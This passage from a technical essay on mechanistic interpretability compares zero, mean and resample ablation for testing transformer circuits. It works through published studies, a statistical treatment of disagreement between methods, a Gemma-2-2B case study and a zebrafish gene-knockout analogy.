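- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
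- whether to noise or denoise
- whether to overwrite the circuit or everything else

The seven earlier studies they compared used seven different combinations.

The choice between overwriting components and overwriting connections had a large effect on the IOI results. Overwriting a head changes what every later component receives from it, while overwriting a connection changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by overwriting heads. Their test therefore left some connections intact that were not part of the circuit, such as those from the previous-token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues overwrote those connections too, the circuit's score rose from the published 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference to nearly 150 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means the isolated circuit favours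 the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the higher score isn't a better result. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because overwriting connections tests the original hypothesis most closely.

Ablating with values from individual prompts instead of the mean lowered the score, clearly for heads and less clearly for connections. Ablating at every token position also lowered it. The score also depended on how many prompts were averaged. About four were enough to reproduce the published 87 per cent, and larger samples gave higher scores.

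The linear model used earlier to compare swapping and zeroing helps to explain this last effect. If a component's contribution varies with variance $\sigma^2$, replacing it with the average of $n$ random donors changes the output by a mean square of

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The earlier result for resample ablation, $2\sigma^2$, is for one donor, and the result for mean ablation, $\sigma^2$, is for a very large sample. A mean over four prompts gives $1.25\sigma^2$, so it still contains some of the false information that a single donor would insert. Miller and colleagues suspect that such noisy means push the model towards particular wrong answers. In a linear network, however, the average logit difference would be the same for any number of prompts $n$, so a systematic rise with $n$ suggests that later layers respond nonlinearly to the inserted values.

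The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average. Miller and colleagues also calculated the percentage for each prompt and averaged the results, which gave much higher scores. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The first method divides 2 by 2.5 to get 80 per cent. The second averages 50 and 200 per cent to get 125 per cent.

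Scores for single prompts varied widely. Some reached tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the full model's logit difference, which is the denominator, is close to zero on those prompts. Even the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit does not match the model on many prompts, despite its good average.

### Whether the ablation determines the task

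The most extreme case involved a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that an earlier study had identified as recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Miller and colleagues kept only that circuit and replaced everything else in the model with values from a prompt about another athlete. The circuit never gave the right answer, although guessing would be right a third of the time. Mean ablation of the whole model gave roughly the same accuracy as guessing.

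Miller and colleagues call this resampling, but it is counterfactual patching in the terms used here, because every donor athlete played a different sport from the original and the inserted values always supported a wrong answer. If the donors had been random and the sports equally common, a third would have shared the original athlete's sport, and a fully overwritten model would have scored about 33 per cent. The earlier study aimed to locate where recall happens, not to find a circuit that works alone, so the score of zero doesn't refute it. Knocking out the circuit destroyed performance under both methods.

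Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a correct circuit, because the ablation is part of the task. With zero ablation on IOI, the circuit has to compute that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences already supplies that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name.

A small transformer compiled with Tracr, whose correct circuit is known, illustrates the point. The program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so resampling it changes nothing, while zeroing it breaks the program. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic search methods on this network using an answer key based on zero ablation, although the methods themselves searched by resampling or an approximation to it. The methods therefore scored lower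 for omitting a connection that has no effect under resampling. With a key based on resampling, and with all three methods searching over connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

When the researchers presented this work on a forum, a reader objected that a clear enough question has one correct ablation. For example, the reader said, zero ablation is the right choice for learning how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. The researchers agreed and said they had meant the same thing by their claim that the ablation determines the task. They also accepted another reader's correction that mean ablation over ordinary web text would work as well as zero ablation for finding the mechanism that makes the model output a name, since an average over web text doesn't contain the information that a name should come next.

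So the two sides hardly differ in principle. In practice, a question such as "which components choose the name?" rules out zero ablation but leaves open whether to insert a mean or individual donors. A reader asked whether anyone would want the mean except as a cheap approximation to resampling. The researchers answered that a single donor pushes the model towards one particular wrong output. The reader then suggested that both methods approximate the same ideal. If $f(x, y)$ is the output when the circuit runs on $x$ and everything else has donor values $y$, the ideal is

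$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[f(x, y)\big],$$

the average output over all donors. Mean ablation computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$ instead, and a single resampled run computes $f(x, y)$ for one $y$. Averaging many resampled runs would approach the ideal, but reporting only that average would hide how often the circuit fails with individual donors.

### Knocking out the same components or keeping only them

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran both tests with all three standard replacement values. The model has the architecture of GPT-2 small, and its 46,080 components are single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. For each prediction, Oskin selected the few dozen components that contribute most to the predicted token's logit, enough to account for 90 per cent of the net total.

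| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock out the chosen components: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only the chosen components: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The three methods agree to within seven points on the knockout test because each one removes the large contributions that the prediction needs. They differ by up to 30 points on the keep-only test. Oskin argues that zero ablation makes the circuit look better than it is. Most of the model's internal contributions work against the predicted token, and zeroing everything outside the circuit removes those contributions.

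Suppose, for example, that the chosen components put the right answer 8 logits ahead of the highest-scoring wrong answer. The remaining components add 6 logits that are specific to this prompt and subtract 4 on every prompt, so the lead in the intact model is 10 logits.

| What replaces the remaining components | Calculation | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, they run normally | 8 + 6 − 4 | 10 |
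| zero | 8 | 8 |
| mean | 8 − 4 | 4 |
| output on a prompt where the rival is right | 8 − 6 − 4 | −2 |

In the intact model, the components outside the circuit have a constant effect that works against the circuit's answer. Zero ablation removes this effect. Mean ablation keeps it, as does replacing the components' activations with those from a donor input, which also adds support for the donor input's answer.

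Oskin's figures fit this account but don't establish it. Although the opposing contributions in this model total about 20 times the net, the chosen components carry 90 per cent of the net, so the remaining support must slightly outweigh the opposition. Deleting all the remaining components, with the chosen ones held at their normal outputs, would therefore lower the answer's logit by about a tenth rather than raise it. Zero ablation gives the circuit a higher score than the other methods do only if those methods preserve more of the opposition than of the support, as in the example, or if the chosen components recompute their outputs more successfully after zeroing.

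Zeroing can also make a keep-only test too easy. In another experiment, Oskin zeroed every component at the final position, leaving only the last word's embedding there, and the model still gave the same token on 12 per cent of the predictions. After excluding these cases, Oskin searched for the smallest set of components that could still produce the right token with all the others at that position zeroed. The median set had eight members, and eight random components did not work on any of 115 predictions.

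To check whether such small sets depend on zeroing the other components, Oskin instead replaced those components with a linear estimate of what each layer routinely adds. A separate search then found a median of 18 components, compared with 16 under zeroing. This answers the objection that a nearly empty network is too unnatural to learn from. It doesn't show that the sets would still work if the other components took values from another prompt, because those values, unlike routine processing, push the network toward a different answer.

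### Two more comparisons with a second ablation

In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) found circuits for judging the sentiment of Indonesian text and tested them on Indonesian and four related languages. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, mean-ablating every head outside the circuit preserved 81 per cent of the model's accuracy on Indonesian, compared with 39 to 43 per cent when the heads kept were one of three control sets of the same size. Knocking out the circuit lowered accuracy by 53 per cent, compared with 2 to 14 per cent for the controls.

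The keep-only test was less informative for Buginese. The circuit scored 103 per cent, but the controls also scored 82 to 88 per cent, probably because the intact model does little better on Buginese than a damaged model that guesses. The knockout test still distinguished the circuit from the controls, with a drop of 17 per cent for the circuit and at most 2 per cent for the controls.

When Nur'aini and colleagues repeated the tests with zero ablation, the keep-only scores became more variable, but the circuit still had the largest average knockout effect in both sizes of Llama. Some sets of heads scored well in the keep-only test although knocking them out did little damage, so Nur'aini and colleagues treat the knockout as more diagnostic for this check. That is reasonable for choosing which heads to train further, which is their purpose, but a knockout doesn't test whether the circuit can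 do the task alone.

Li and Subramani, whose knockout results held under both zero and mean ablation, used a measure that removes some of the dependence on the replacement value. They ablate the circuit, ablate a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and calculate

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

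Subtracting the control set's accuracy drop from the circuit's cancels any damage that the replacement value does to both. If zeroing lowered accuracy by ten points more than mean ablation did for both sets, the difference would stay the same. A keep-only test can also use random controls, but the circuit and the control then each have to work in a heavily altered network. If both fail, the comparison is uninformative.

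### When a difference vanishes along with the accuracy

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a reader could mistake such a failure for a conflict between methods. The study tests whether language models use different circuits for common and rare words. Makou and colleagues tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on copying a word that had appeared earlier in a list. They searched for circuits for each of four ranges of word frequency, and for a mixed control, using ACDC, a program that resamples one connection at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

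The circuits for different frequency ranges contained different connections. To test whether these differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all the circuits shared, added those found for only one range, and compared the gain in accuracy on that range with the gain on the others. With resample ablation, the gain was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points larger on the matching range. This advantage was statistically significant in every model, though small compared with a total gain of up to 76 points. With mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model. With zero ablation, it was at most 1.2 points and changed sign in two models.

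Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage is a product of resampling and not a sign of specialised computation. But zero ablation lowered the larger models' accuracy to near chance, which on this task is close to zero, leaving little room for an advantage to appear. In the largest model, the advantage under resampling was about 3 per cent of the total gain. If zeroing left a total gain of only 5 percentage points, the same share would be 0.15 points. Each of the 225 test prompts is worth 0.44 points, so an unchanged relative advantage would be almost impossible to detect, and the zero result for these models doesn't contradict the resampling result.

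The mean-ablation result is better evidence because the circuits kept an accuracy of 14 to 68 per cent, enough for an advantage to appear. Even so, a significant result under one method and a non-significant one under another don't prove that the effects differ. Makou and colleagues calculate that an advantage must be at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, for their transfer test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The advantage under resampling was barely larger than that, and lower accuracy under mean ablation could have made the advantage there smaller. Comparing the two advantages directly, on models and prompts where both methods leave reasonable accuracy, would show whether they differ.

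The main conclusion doesn't depend on this dispute. Under resampling, connections found for one frequency range helped the other ranges 81 to 97 per cent as much as their own, so the connections were mostly interchangeable.

The study also found that leaving extra connections open can inflate accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The more permissive test kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. On IOI, however, closing the extra connections had raised the score. The results are compatible because some of the extra connections on IOI evidently reduced the model's preference for the right name, and a circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's, while accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent.

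### Fitting a circuit to its background

Methods that search for small circuits usually optimise them against one replacement value, so the circuits may come to rely on it. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, goes further and trains the model itself. The procedure repeatedly closes the least important connections, then trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's output through the remaining ones. A later component $r$ receives

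$$x_r = \sum_w \big[z_{wr}\,a_w + (1 - z_{wr})\,\tilde{a}_w\big],$$

where $a_w$ is the output of an earlier component $w$ on the original prompt, $\tilde{a}_w$ is its output on a paired prompt with a different answer, and $z_{wr}$ is 1 for an open connection and 0 for a closed one. Senthil Kumar rejects zeroing because it would confuse the importance of a connection with the unfamiliarity of the altered state.

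In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, the trained circuits were smaller than those the best established method found in the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. On IOI, the procedure kept 24 heads, 17 of which had documented roles. A circuit of matched accuracy in the unchanged model needed 61 heads, 25 of which had documented roles.

The closed connections still carry everything the two prompts have in common, such as the grammar and the fact that the next word should be a name. The number of open connections therefore measures only what the model needs to tell the prompts apart. The test is harder in another respect, because the circuits also have to overcome active support for the wrong answer. A circuit that succeeds with counterfactual values may still fail with zeros, because the added weights may rely on the shared information that zeroing would remove.

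A related dispute concerns *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). Gao and colleagues trained models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they pruned the model to a small circuit by setting the other nodes (neurons and similar units) to their average over the training data. The circuits passed both tests, since mean-ablating everything else preserved performance and deleting the circuit's few nodes severely damaged it.

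In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main results in small two-layer models but argued that pruning can produce circuits that the model doesn't use. One test used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to continue a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

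Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, so it must have been using the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low enough loss to count, and many of their circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun on the same-gender sentences, which a keep-only test on the pruning sentences could not have revealed.

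These results don't directly show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are unfaithful, because Drori had switched from mean to zero ablation after finding that zeroing usually gave smaller circuits. A commenter reported generally finding the opposite. Drori acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. Repeating the nonsense task with mean ablation would show how much of the problem comes from zeroing and how much from the search.

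Part of the problem is the final normalisation, which amplifies the output of the few surviving nodes. When Drori fixed the normalisation at its values in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing it improved the circuits' answers on same-gender sentences in one model but made them worse in another, so it isn't a complete remedy.

### Letting an adversary choose what to ablate

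Another commenter on Drori's post explained more generally that someone who can choose which nodes to ablate in a large network can find a set whose effects cancel in exactly the way needed to produce the right answer. Suppose two nodes outside a circuit add +5 and −5 to the logit difference. Ablating both leaves the difference unchanged, so neither appears to matter in a keep-only test, even though ablating either one alone would shift the difference by 5.

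The commenter proposed letting an adversary decide which of the excluded nodes to ablate. If $C$ is the circuit and $R$ is any set of nodes outside it, the usual test measures the loss when $R$ contains all of them. The adversarial test measures

$$\max_{R \,\subseteq\, \text{nodes outside } C} \text{loss}(\text{ablate } R),$$

and searches for the worst $R$ by gradient ascent. If the excluded nodes really don't matter, it should make no difference which of them the experimenter ablates. The adversary has to choose one set for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts. According to the commenter, this test also makes it unnecessary to fix the normalisation.

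The adversary chooses which nodes to ablate, but the experimenter still has to choose the replacement values. Li and Janson's optimal constants are the least harmful, and circuits found with them are smaller and have lower loss than circuits found with earlier methods. A circuit that fails even with these constants has clearly left out something important, but a circuit that passes may still depend on them.

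The adversarial test may be too strict for ordinary networks. If opposing contributions are as large as Oskin measured, an adversary could remove much of the scattered support for an answer and leave the opposing contributions in place. Almost any small circuit would then fail, even one that contains every component a researcher would consider part of the mechanism. This would refute the claim that the rest of the network is irrelevant, but not the claim that the circuit does the task when the rest of the network is in its normal state.

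An adversary can instead choose the prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for inputs on which three published circuits, including the one for IOI, differ most from the full model. Such a search would help with a case like Drori's pronoun circuits, provided it included sentences with two names of the same gender.

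## Working from a pattern of disagreement to a narrower claim

Two ablation methods can disagree because of any of the mechanisms described so far, or by chance. An experimenter should first check that the disagreement is not due to chance, then list the explanations that fit it, and then run an experiment for which those explanations predict different results. The experimenter can then claim about the component only what holds under every remaining explanation.

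### Ruling out noise

Each method should use the same prompts, token positions, metric and reference distribution. The experimenter can then subtract one method's effect from the other's on each prompt and calculate a confidence interval for the average difference. If the effects have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ over $n$ samples, the standard error of the average difference is

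$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n}}.$$

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that mathematics scores dropped by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, with standard deviations of 6.8 and 5.9 across four random subsamples of the data. The uncertainty in the 4.3-point difference depends on whether both methods used the same subsamples. If the two sets of results are unrelated, the difference has a standard error of 4.5 points. If both methods used the same subsamples and their results had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error would be 1.5. The difference would then fall just short of significance, since four samples require a gap of about 3.2 standard errors.

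Guo and colleagues use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws prompts at random with replacement and recalculates the result. They keep each prompt's clean, swapped and zeroed outputs together in every draw. Resample ablation also needs several donors for each prompt, because a single donor may be unusually harmful, but extra donors don't make up for a small number of prompts.

Whole circuits vary more than the effects of single components. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched connections in GPT-2 small one prompt at a time. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean, so an average over 100 prompts would have a standard error of only about 5 per cent of the mean. But circuit searches usually replace exact patching with a faster gradient-based approximation, whose standard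 deviation often exceeded its mean. The searches then keep only the top-scoring connections, so a small change in a score can add or remove one.

Méloux and colleagues repeated such searches on 100 bootstrapped datasets and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across models and tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share 72 per cent of their connections. Newly generated datasets gave a higher average, 0.790, so the bootstrap figure may be too low.

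These figures are a baseline for comparing ablation methods. Suppose circuits found with mean ablation and with counterfactual patching have an index of 0.5. If circuits found with mean ablation alone have an index of only 0.56 when the data change, the choice of method explains little of the difference. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

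A change in another setting can look like an effect of the ablation. Méloux and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the task of completing a later year, and switched both from mean to counterfactual values and from summing scores to taking their median. The two circuits had an index of only 0.086, but the published circuit sizes show that the replacement value wasn't responsible. When they summed the scores both times, mean values gave a circuit of 28 connections and counterfactual values gave one of 16, with an index of 0.571. That equals 16/28, so the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one. The median version had 10 connections, only 3 of which were in the circuit of 28.

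The way the mean was calculated mattered more than the choice to use it. Averaging separately at each token position gave a circuit of 33 connections, only 14 of which were also in the circuit found with the pooled mean. The share of prompts on which the circuit and the model gave different answers also rose, from 19 to 41 per cent.

### Reading the pattern

The table lists six common patterns that may remain after these checks.

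| Pattern | Possible explanations | Test that separates them | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation has a large effect, mean ablation a small one | Later layers rely on a constant; zero creates an unnatural state; the average still contains the signal | Insert values between the average and zero; hold later neurons within their natural ranges; average over inputs without the feature | The network needs the component's output, but perhaps nothing specific to the input |
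| Swapping has a large effect, zeroing a small one | The donor supplies false information; its value clashes with the rest of the run | Use donors that share the feature under study but differ in other ways | Later layers respond to what the component supplies, but may not need it |
| Denoising has a large effect, noising a small one | Other components can do the same job; later heads offset the loss in the clean run | Ablate the component together with each suspected partner | Restoring the component helps on this corrupted prompt, but the intact model can largely do without it |
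| Noising has a large effect, denoising a small one | The behaviour needs several components at once; the corrupted prompt leaves later components nothing to work on | Restore the component with its partners; corrupt less of the prompt | The clean run needs the component, but the component isn't enough by itself |
| Every single ablation has a small effect, joint ablation a large one | Small losses add up; components duplicate each other; later components compensate | Compare the joint loss with the sum of the single losses; ablate one component while freezing the others | The group matters, but the single results don't rank its members |
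| Methods agree on a knockout test but not on a keep-only test | Small differences add up over many components; zeroing removes opposition; the circuit relies on information from outside | Ablate random portions of the rest of the network, increasing in size; compare donors with the same answer and with a different one | The behaviour needs the circuit, which is sufficient only with the stated replacement value |

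Every pattern in the table can have more than one cause. Two toy networks can give the same results under every standard ablation and still work differently. In the earlier worked example, the component outputs $a = 10 + s$ for a label $s$ of +1 or −1, and the logit difference is $3s + a - 10$. In a second network, later layers also use $a - 10$ but clip it to between −1 and +1, and a unit that is inactive on natural inputs subtracts 9 whenever $a$ falls below 1.

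| Value in the component's place | Logit difference, first network | Logit difference, second network |
|---|---|---|
| its own output, $10+s$ | $4s$ | $4s$ |
| the average, 10 | $3s$ | $3s$ |
| the output for the opposite label, $10-s$ | $2s$ | $2s$ |
| zero | $3s-10$ | $3s-10$ |
| 5 | $3s-5$ | $3s-1$ |

Zeroing harms the first network because it removes a constant that the rest of the network relies on. It harms the second mainly because it activates a unit that no natural input activates. The four usual replacements don't distinguish these networks, but inserting 5 does. The first network then gets every input with $s = +1$ wrong, while the second gets every input right. A real component may show a mixture of both effects, so the result would be a curve to interpret rather than a clear answer.

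Interaction effects are ambiguous in the same way. On IOI, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive interaction effects both for heads that detect the repeated name and for heads that push the model away from the right answer.

### Why a single disagreement score isn't enough

It is tempting to summarise all this in one number. Mechanistic Validity's *Woodward Interventionism*, a web page describing tests for interpretability claims, defines a misalignment score for a component $c$ as

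$$\text{Misalign}(c) = \operatorname{Var}_{\text{methods}}\big[\operatorname{rank}(c)\big].$$

The score is the variance of the component's importance rank across ablation methods. According to the page, a high score is a reason for caution but doesn't show which method is correct.

The score also loses the direction of the disagreement. Suppose one component ranks 1st by zero ablation and 9th by resample ablation, and another has those ranks reversed. Both have a variance of 16, but the first probably supplies something constant, while the second probably carries content that varies between inputs. A researcher would run different tests on them and reach different claims.

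Ranks also leave out the size of an effect. A component that ranks first under every method has a score of 0, even if its effect is 5 logits under one method and 0.1 under another. Components that hardly matter can score highly because small errors change their ranks. Signed differences between pairs of methods, such as the effect under zero ablation minus the effect under mean ablation, keep the size and direction of the gap. If the experimenter reports these differences in logits with paired confidence intervals, readers can see which method gives the larger effect and whether the gap is large enough to matter.

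### The Gemma-2-2B case

The procedure can narrow the claim about the head in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to drive a signal for repeated words under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. In that experiment, from May 2026, the author trained a sparse autoencoder and tested its features on 2,000 artificial sequences in which the token pair A B appears and A then recurs. Feature F15289 responds to the second occurrence of a word, and F14740 seems to respond to parallel or repeated phrasing. The author ablated heads in layer 12 one at a time.

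| Head ablated | Feature | Change under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | F15289 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | F15289 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | F15289 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | F15289 | about 0 | +14% |
| 6 | F14740 | about −30% | about −30% |

The author attributes the disagreement over head 3 to an off-distribution state, since Gemma's heads never output exactly zero in training.

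The feature's location suggests a simpler explanation. Head 3 may just have a constant output that pushes the feature up, which zeroing the head would remove and mean ablation would preserve. According to senator1's model card, *SAE*, the autoencoder reads the residual stream immediately after layer 12, which contains the ablated heads. Only normalisation and one MLP block come between a head's output and the feature, which leaves little computation that could react unpredictably. This explanation is an inference from the setup, and no published experiment has tested it.

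The arithmetic is the same as in the worked example. Let $u(x)$ be what head 3 writes into the stream, $\mu$ its average, and $w$ the direction along which the autoencoder reads F15289. If the MLP block and the normalisation scales stay fixed, the two ablations change the feature's input by

$$\text{zero: } -w\cdot u(x), \qquad \text{mean: } w\cdot\big(\mu - u(x)\big).$$

The author averaged the head's output over the same sequences used for the test. If the average also comes from the same token positions, the second expression averages to exactly zero, however much the head's output varies. The percentages appear to be changes in the feature's average activation, and on that metric mean ablation could show almost no effect even if the head carried a lot of information specific to each sequence. The mean-ablation result is therefore weaker evidence against the head than it looks. A better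 metric would be how well the feature separates sequences with a repetition from matched sequences without one.

Under the constant-output explanation, the head may support the feature on all text or only where a token has repeated. Every test sequence contains a repetition, so an average over them would preserve a signal for repetition. The induction head in GPT-2 small that stayed active throughout repeated text had the same problem. If head 3 supports the feature only where a token has repeated, it could be doing what the zero-ablation result suggested.

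Four tests would separate these explanations.

| Test | Bad reaction to zero | Constant support on all text | Support only where text repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project the head's average output onto $w$ | small | large | large |
| Zero the head while freezing the MLP block and normalisation | feature recovers | feature still falls | feature still falls |
| Resample from other repeated sequences | little change | little change | little change |
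| Resample from sequences without repetition | little change | little change | feature falls |

The projection is the easiest test to run because it needs no ablation. It would support the constant-output explanation if head 3's average output accounted for about half of the feature's usual input. Half would be enough because the autoencoder keeps only the 100 most active features at each token, so a moderate fall in a feature's input can switch the feature off completely. Resampling from other repeated sequences can't distinguish between the three explanations, but it would show whether a fourth is possible, that the feature depends on which token the head copied.

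Several heads may also back each other up. The other heads in layer 12 run in parallel with head 3, so they can't respond when it is ablated, but they could still overlap if the MLP block needs a signal from only one of them. Ablating all eight heads in the layer together, by replacing their outputs with averages from sequences without repetition, would test this. If the feature falls much further than the sum of the drops from ablating each head alone, the heads overlap. If it hardly changes, the signal was probably already in the stream before layer 12.

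The constant-output explanation doesn't fit the published numbers perfectly, because it predicts no average change under mean ablation, yet mean-ablating head 2 raised the feature by 14 per cent. The average may have come from different token positions, or the MLP block may have responded to the change. The result for F14740 is easier to interpret because zero and mean ablation of head 6 reduced the feature equally. The constant part of the head's output therefore seems to matter little, and the feature probably depends on something that varies between sequences. This result also shows that zeroing a head in this layer isn't always misleading.

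For now, the evidence supports only the claim that F15289 depends on head 3's output on these artificial sequences. It doesn't show whether the head detects repetition. The evidence comes from one layer of one model. The author retrained the autoencoder twice and reports the same qualitative finding each time, but the percentages come from a single run.

### A precedent from genetics

Biologists faced a similar conflict between two ways of removing a gene's function. A knockout changes the gene, while a knockdown leaves it intact but blocks production of its protein. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues studied the zebrafish gene *egfl7*, which helps blood vessels form (*Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, 2015). Fish with a severe mutation in the gene looked normal, except that fewer than 5 per cent had brain haemorrhages. Fish injected with a morpholino,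 a synthetic molecule that blocks the gene's messenger RNA, had severe vessel defects.

Rossi and colleagues found evidence against an obvious explanation, that the morpholino was toxic. A toxic morpholino should also harm fish without a working gene, but these mutants were resistant to it. The researchers injected the offspring of parents that each carried one mutant copy, so a quarter of the offspring should have had two. Among 32 embryos with vessel defects, they would have expected 8 with two mutant copies but found only 3. At half the dose, they found 1 among 42.

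A second knockdown technique, which blocks the gene from being read, also caused vessel defects. Rossi and colleagues then found that the mutants, unlike the knockdown fish, made more than five times the normal amount of Emilin3a, a protein that shares a functional region with the missing one. Injecting RNA for two related Emilin proteins rescued many of the fish given the morpholino. The disagreement between the methods had revealed genetic compensation, in which other genes make up for the loss of one.

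Later work showed that defective RNA triggers the compensation. Max Planck PhDnet's *Nature favours Nonsense* (2019) describes *egfl7* mutants that produce no defective RNA. These mutants didn't compensate and had strong vessel defects. The compensation therefore depended on how the researchers had disabled the gene, not just on the loss of its protein.

Genetic compensation doesn't explain every such conflict. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) lists unintended effects of knockdown reagents among the proposed explanations. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* (2024) concludes that the differences often come from off-target or toxic effects, and that compensation can vary with a fish's age.

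The comparison with neural networks is also loose. A mutant fish develops over days and can change which genes it uses, while later components of a network respond within a single run and with fixed weights. But the way Rossi and colleagues tested their explanations carries over. They used the suspect method where the target was already missing, tried a second method with different side effects, and then supplied the proposed substitute. An interpretability researcher can similarly zero a component on prompts where it has nothing relevant to contribute, so any harm can't come from the loss of task information.

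### When a conflict only shows that a method is bad

Conflicting results can't always be resolved as well as they were in the zebrafish case. In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) argues that philosophers overrate the value of using several methods, because real evidence usually conflicts and scientists have no agreed way to combine it. His example is influenza. Clinical experience suggested that the virus spreads by contact, while mathematical models and some experiments suggested that it can spread through the air. Using more kinds of evidence had created this conflict and didn't resolve it. In such cases, he calls agreement across methods "worse than useless" as a guide. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies that such agreement is still important as an aim of inquiry.

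Stegenga distinguishes inconsistency, where methods give contradictory answers to one question, from incongruity, where their results are hard to relate to the same question. Many disagreements between ablation methods are incongruous, since zero ablation tests for any contribution and mean ablation tests only for one that varies across inputs. But ablation has an advantage over influenza research, Stegenga's example, because the experimenter knows exactly which values each method inserted, can calculate the difference between them, and can try any value in between.

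A disagreement can come from an error in one of the methods. When zeroing heads before and after the output matrix gave almost unrelated results, the disagreement wasn't evidence about the heads, because one version wasn't ablating single heads. An experimenter can't use a disagreement to narrow a claim until they have checked that both methods do what they are supposed to do.

The table of patterns creates a different risk. It offers at least two explanations for every result, so a researcher can nearly always find one that fits. Testing all 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small for a difference between two methods at the 5 per cent level would produce about eight false positives even if no real differences existed. An explanation deserves more confidence if the researcher writes down its prediction before the next test and runs that test on new prompts.

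Researchers can also choose the method that gives the result they want. Suppose three methods measure the same effect with equal and independent errors. The largest of the three results will on average exceed the true value by 0.85 standard deviations. Real differences between methods give researchers a wider range of results to choose from. In Oskin's keep-only test, a researcher could report that 33 per cent of predictions survived or that 3 per cent did, depending on the replacement value. Park and colleagues openly took a milder form of this risk when they chose zero ablation partly because it separated their groups of heads better. It is safer to choose the main method to suit the claim before seeing any results, and to report the results of the other methods alongside it.

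These checks are still needed when methods agree, because the methods can share a bias. Stegenga cites a historical study in which several ways of preparing samples for electron microscopes all showed a structure that biologists now regard as an artefact, although other historians dispute that account. Mean and resample ablation both preserve a component's constant output, so their agreement doesn't show whether the network needs that constant. Zero, mean and resample ablation of a single head can all fail to reveal its importance if a backup head takes over. Trying another replacement value wouldn't fix this, but ablating the head and its backup together could.
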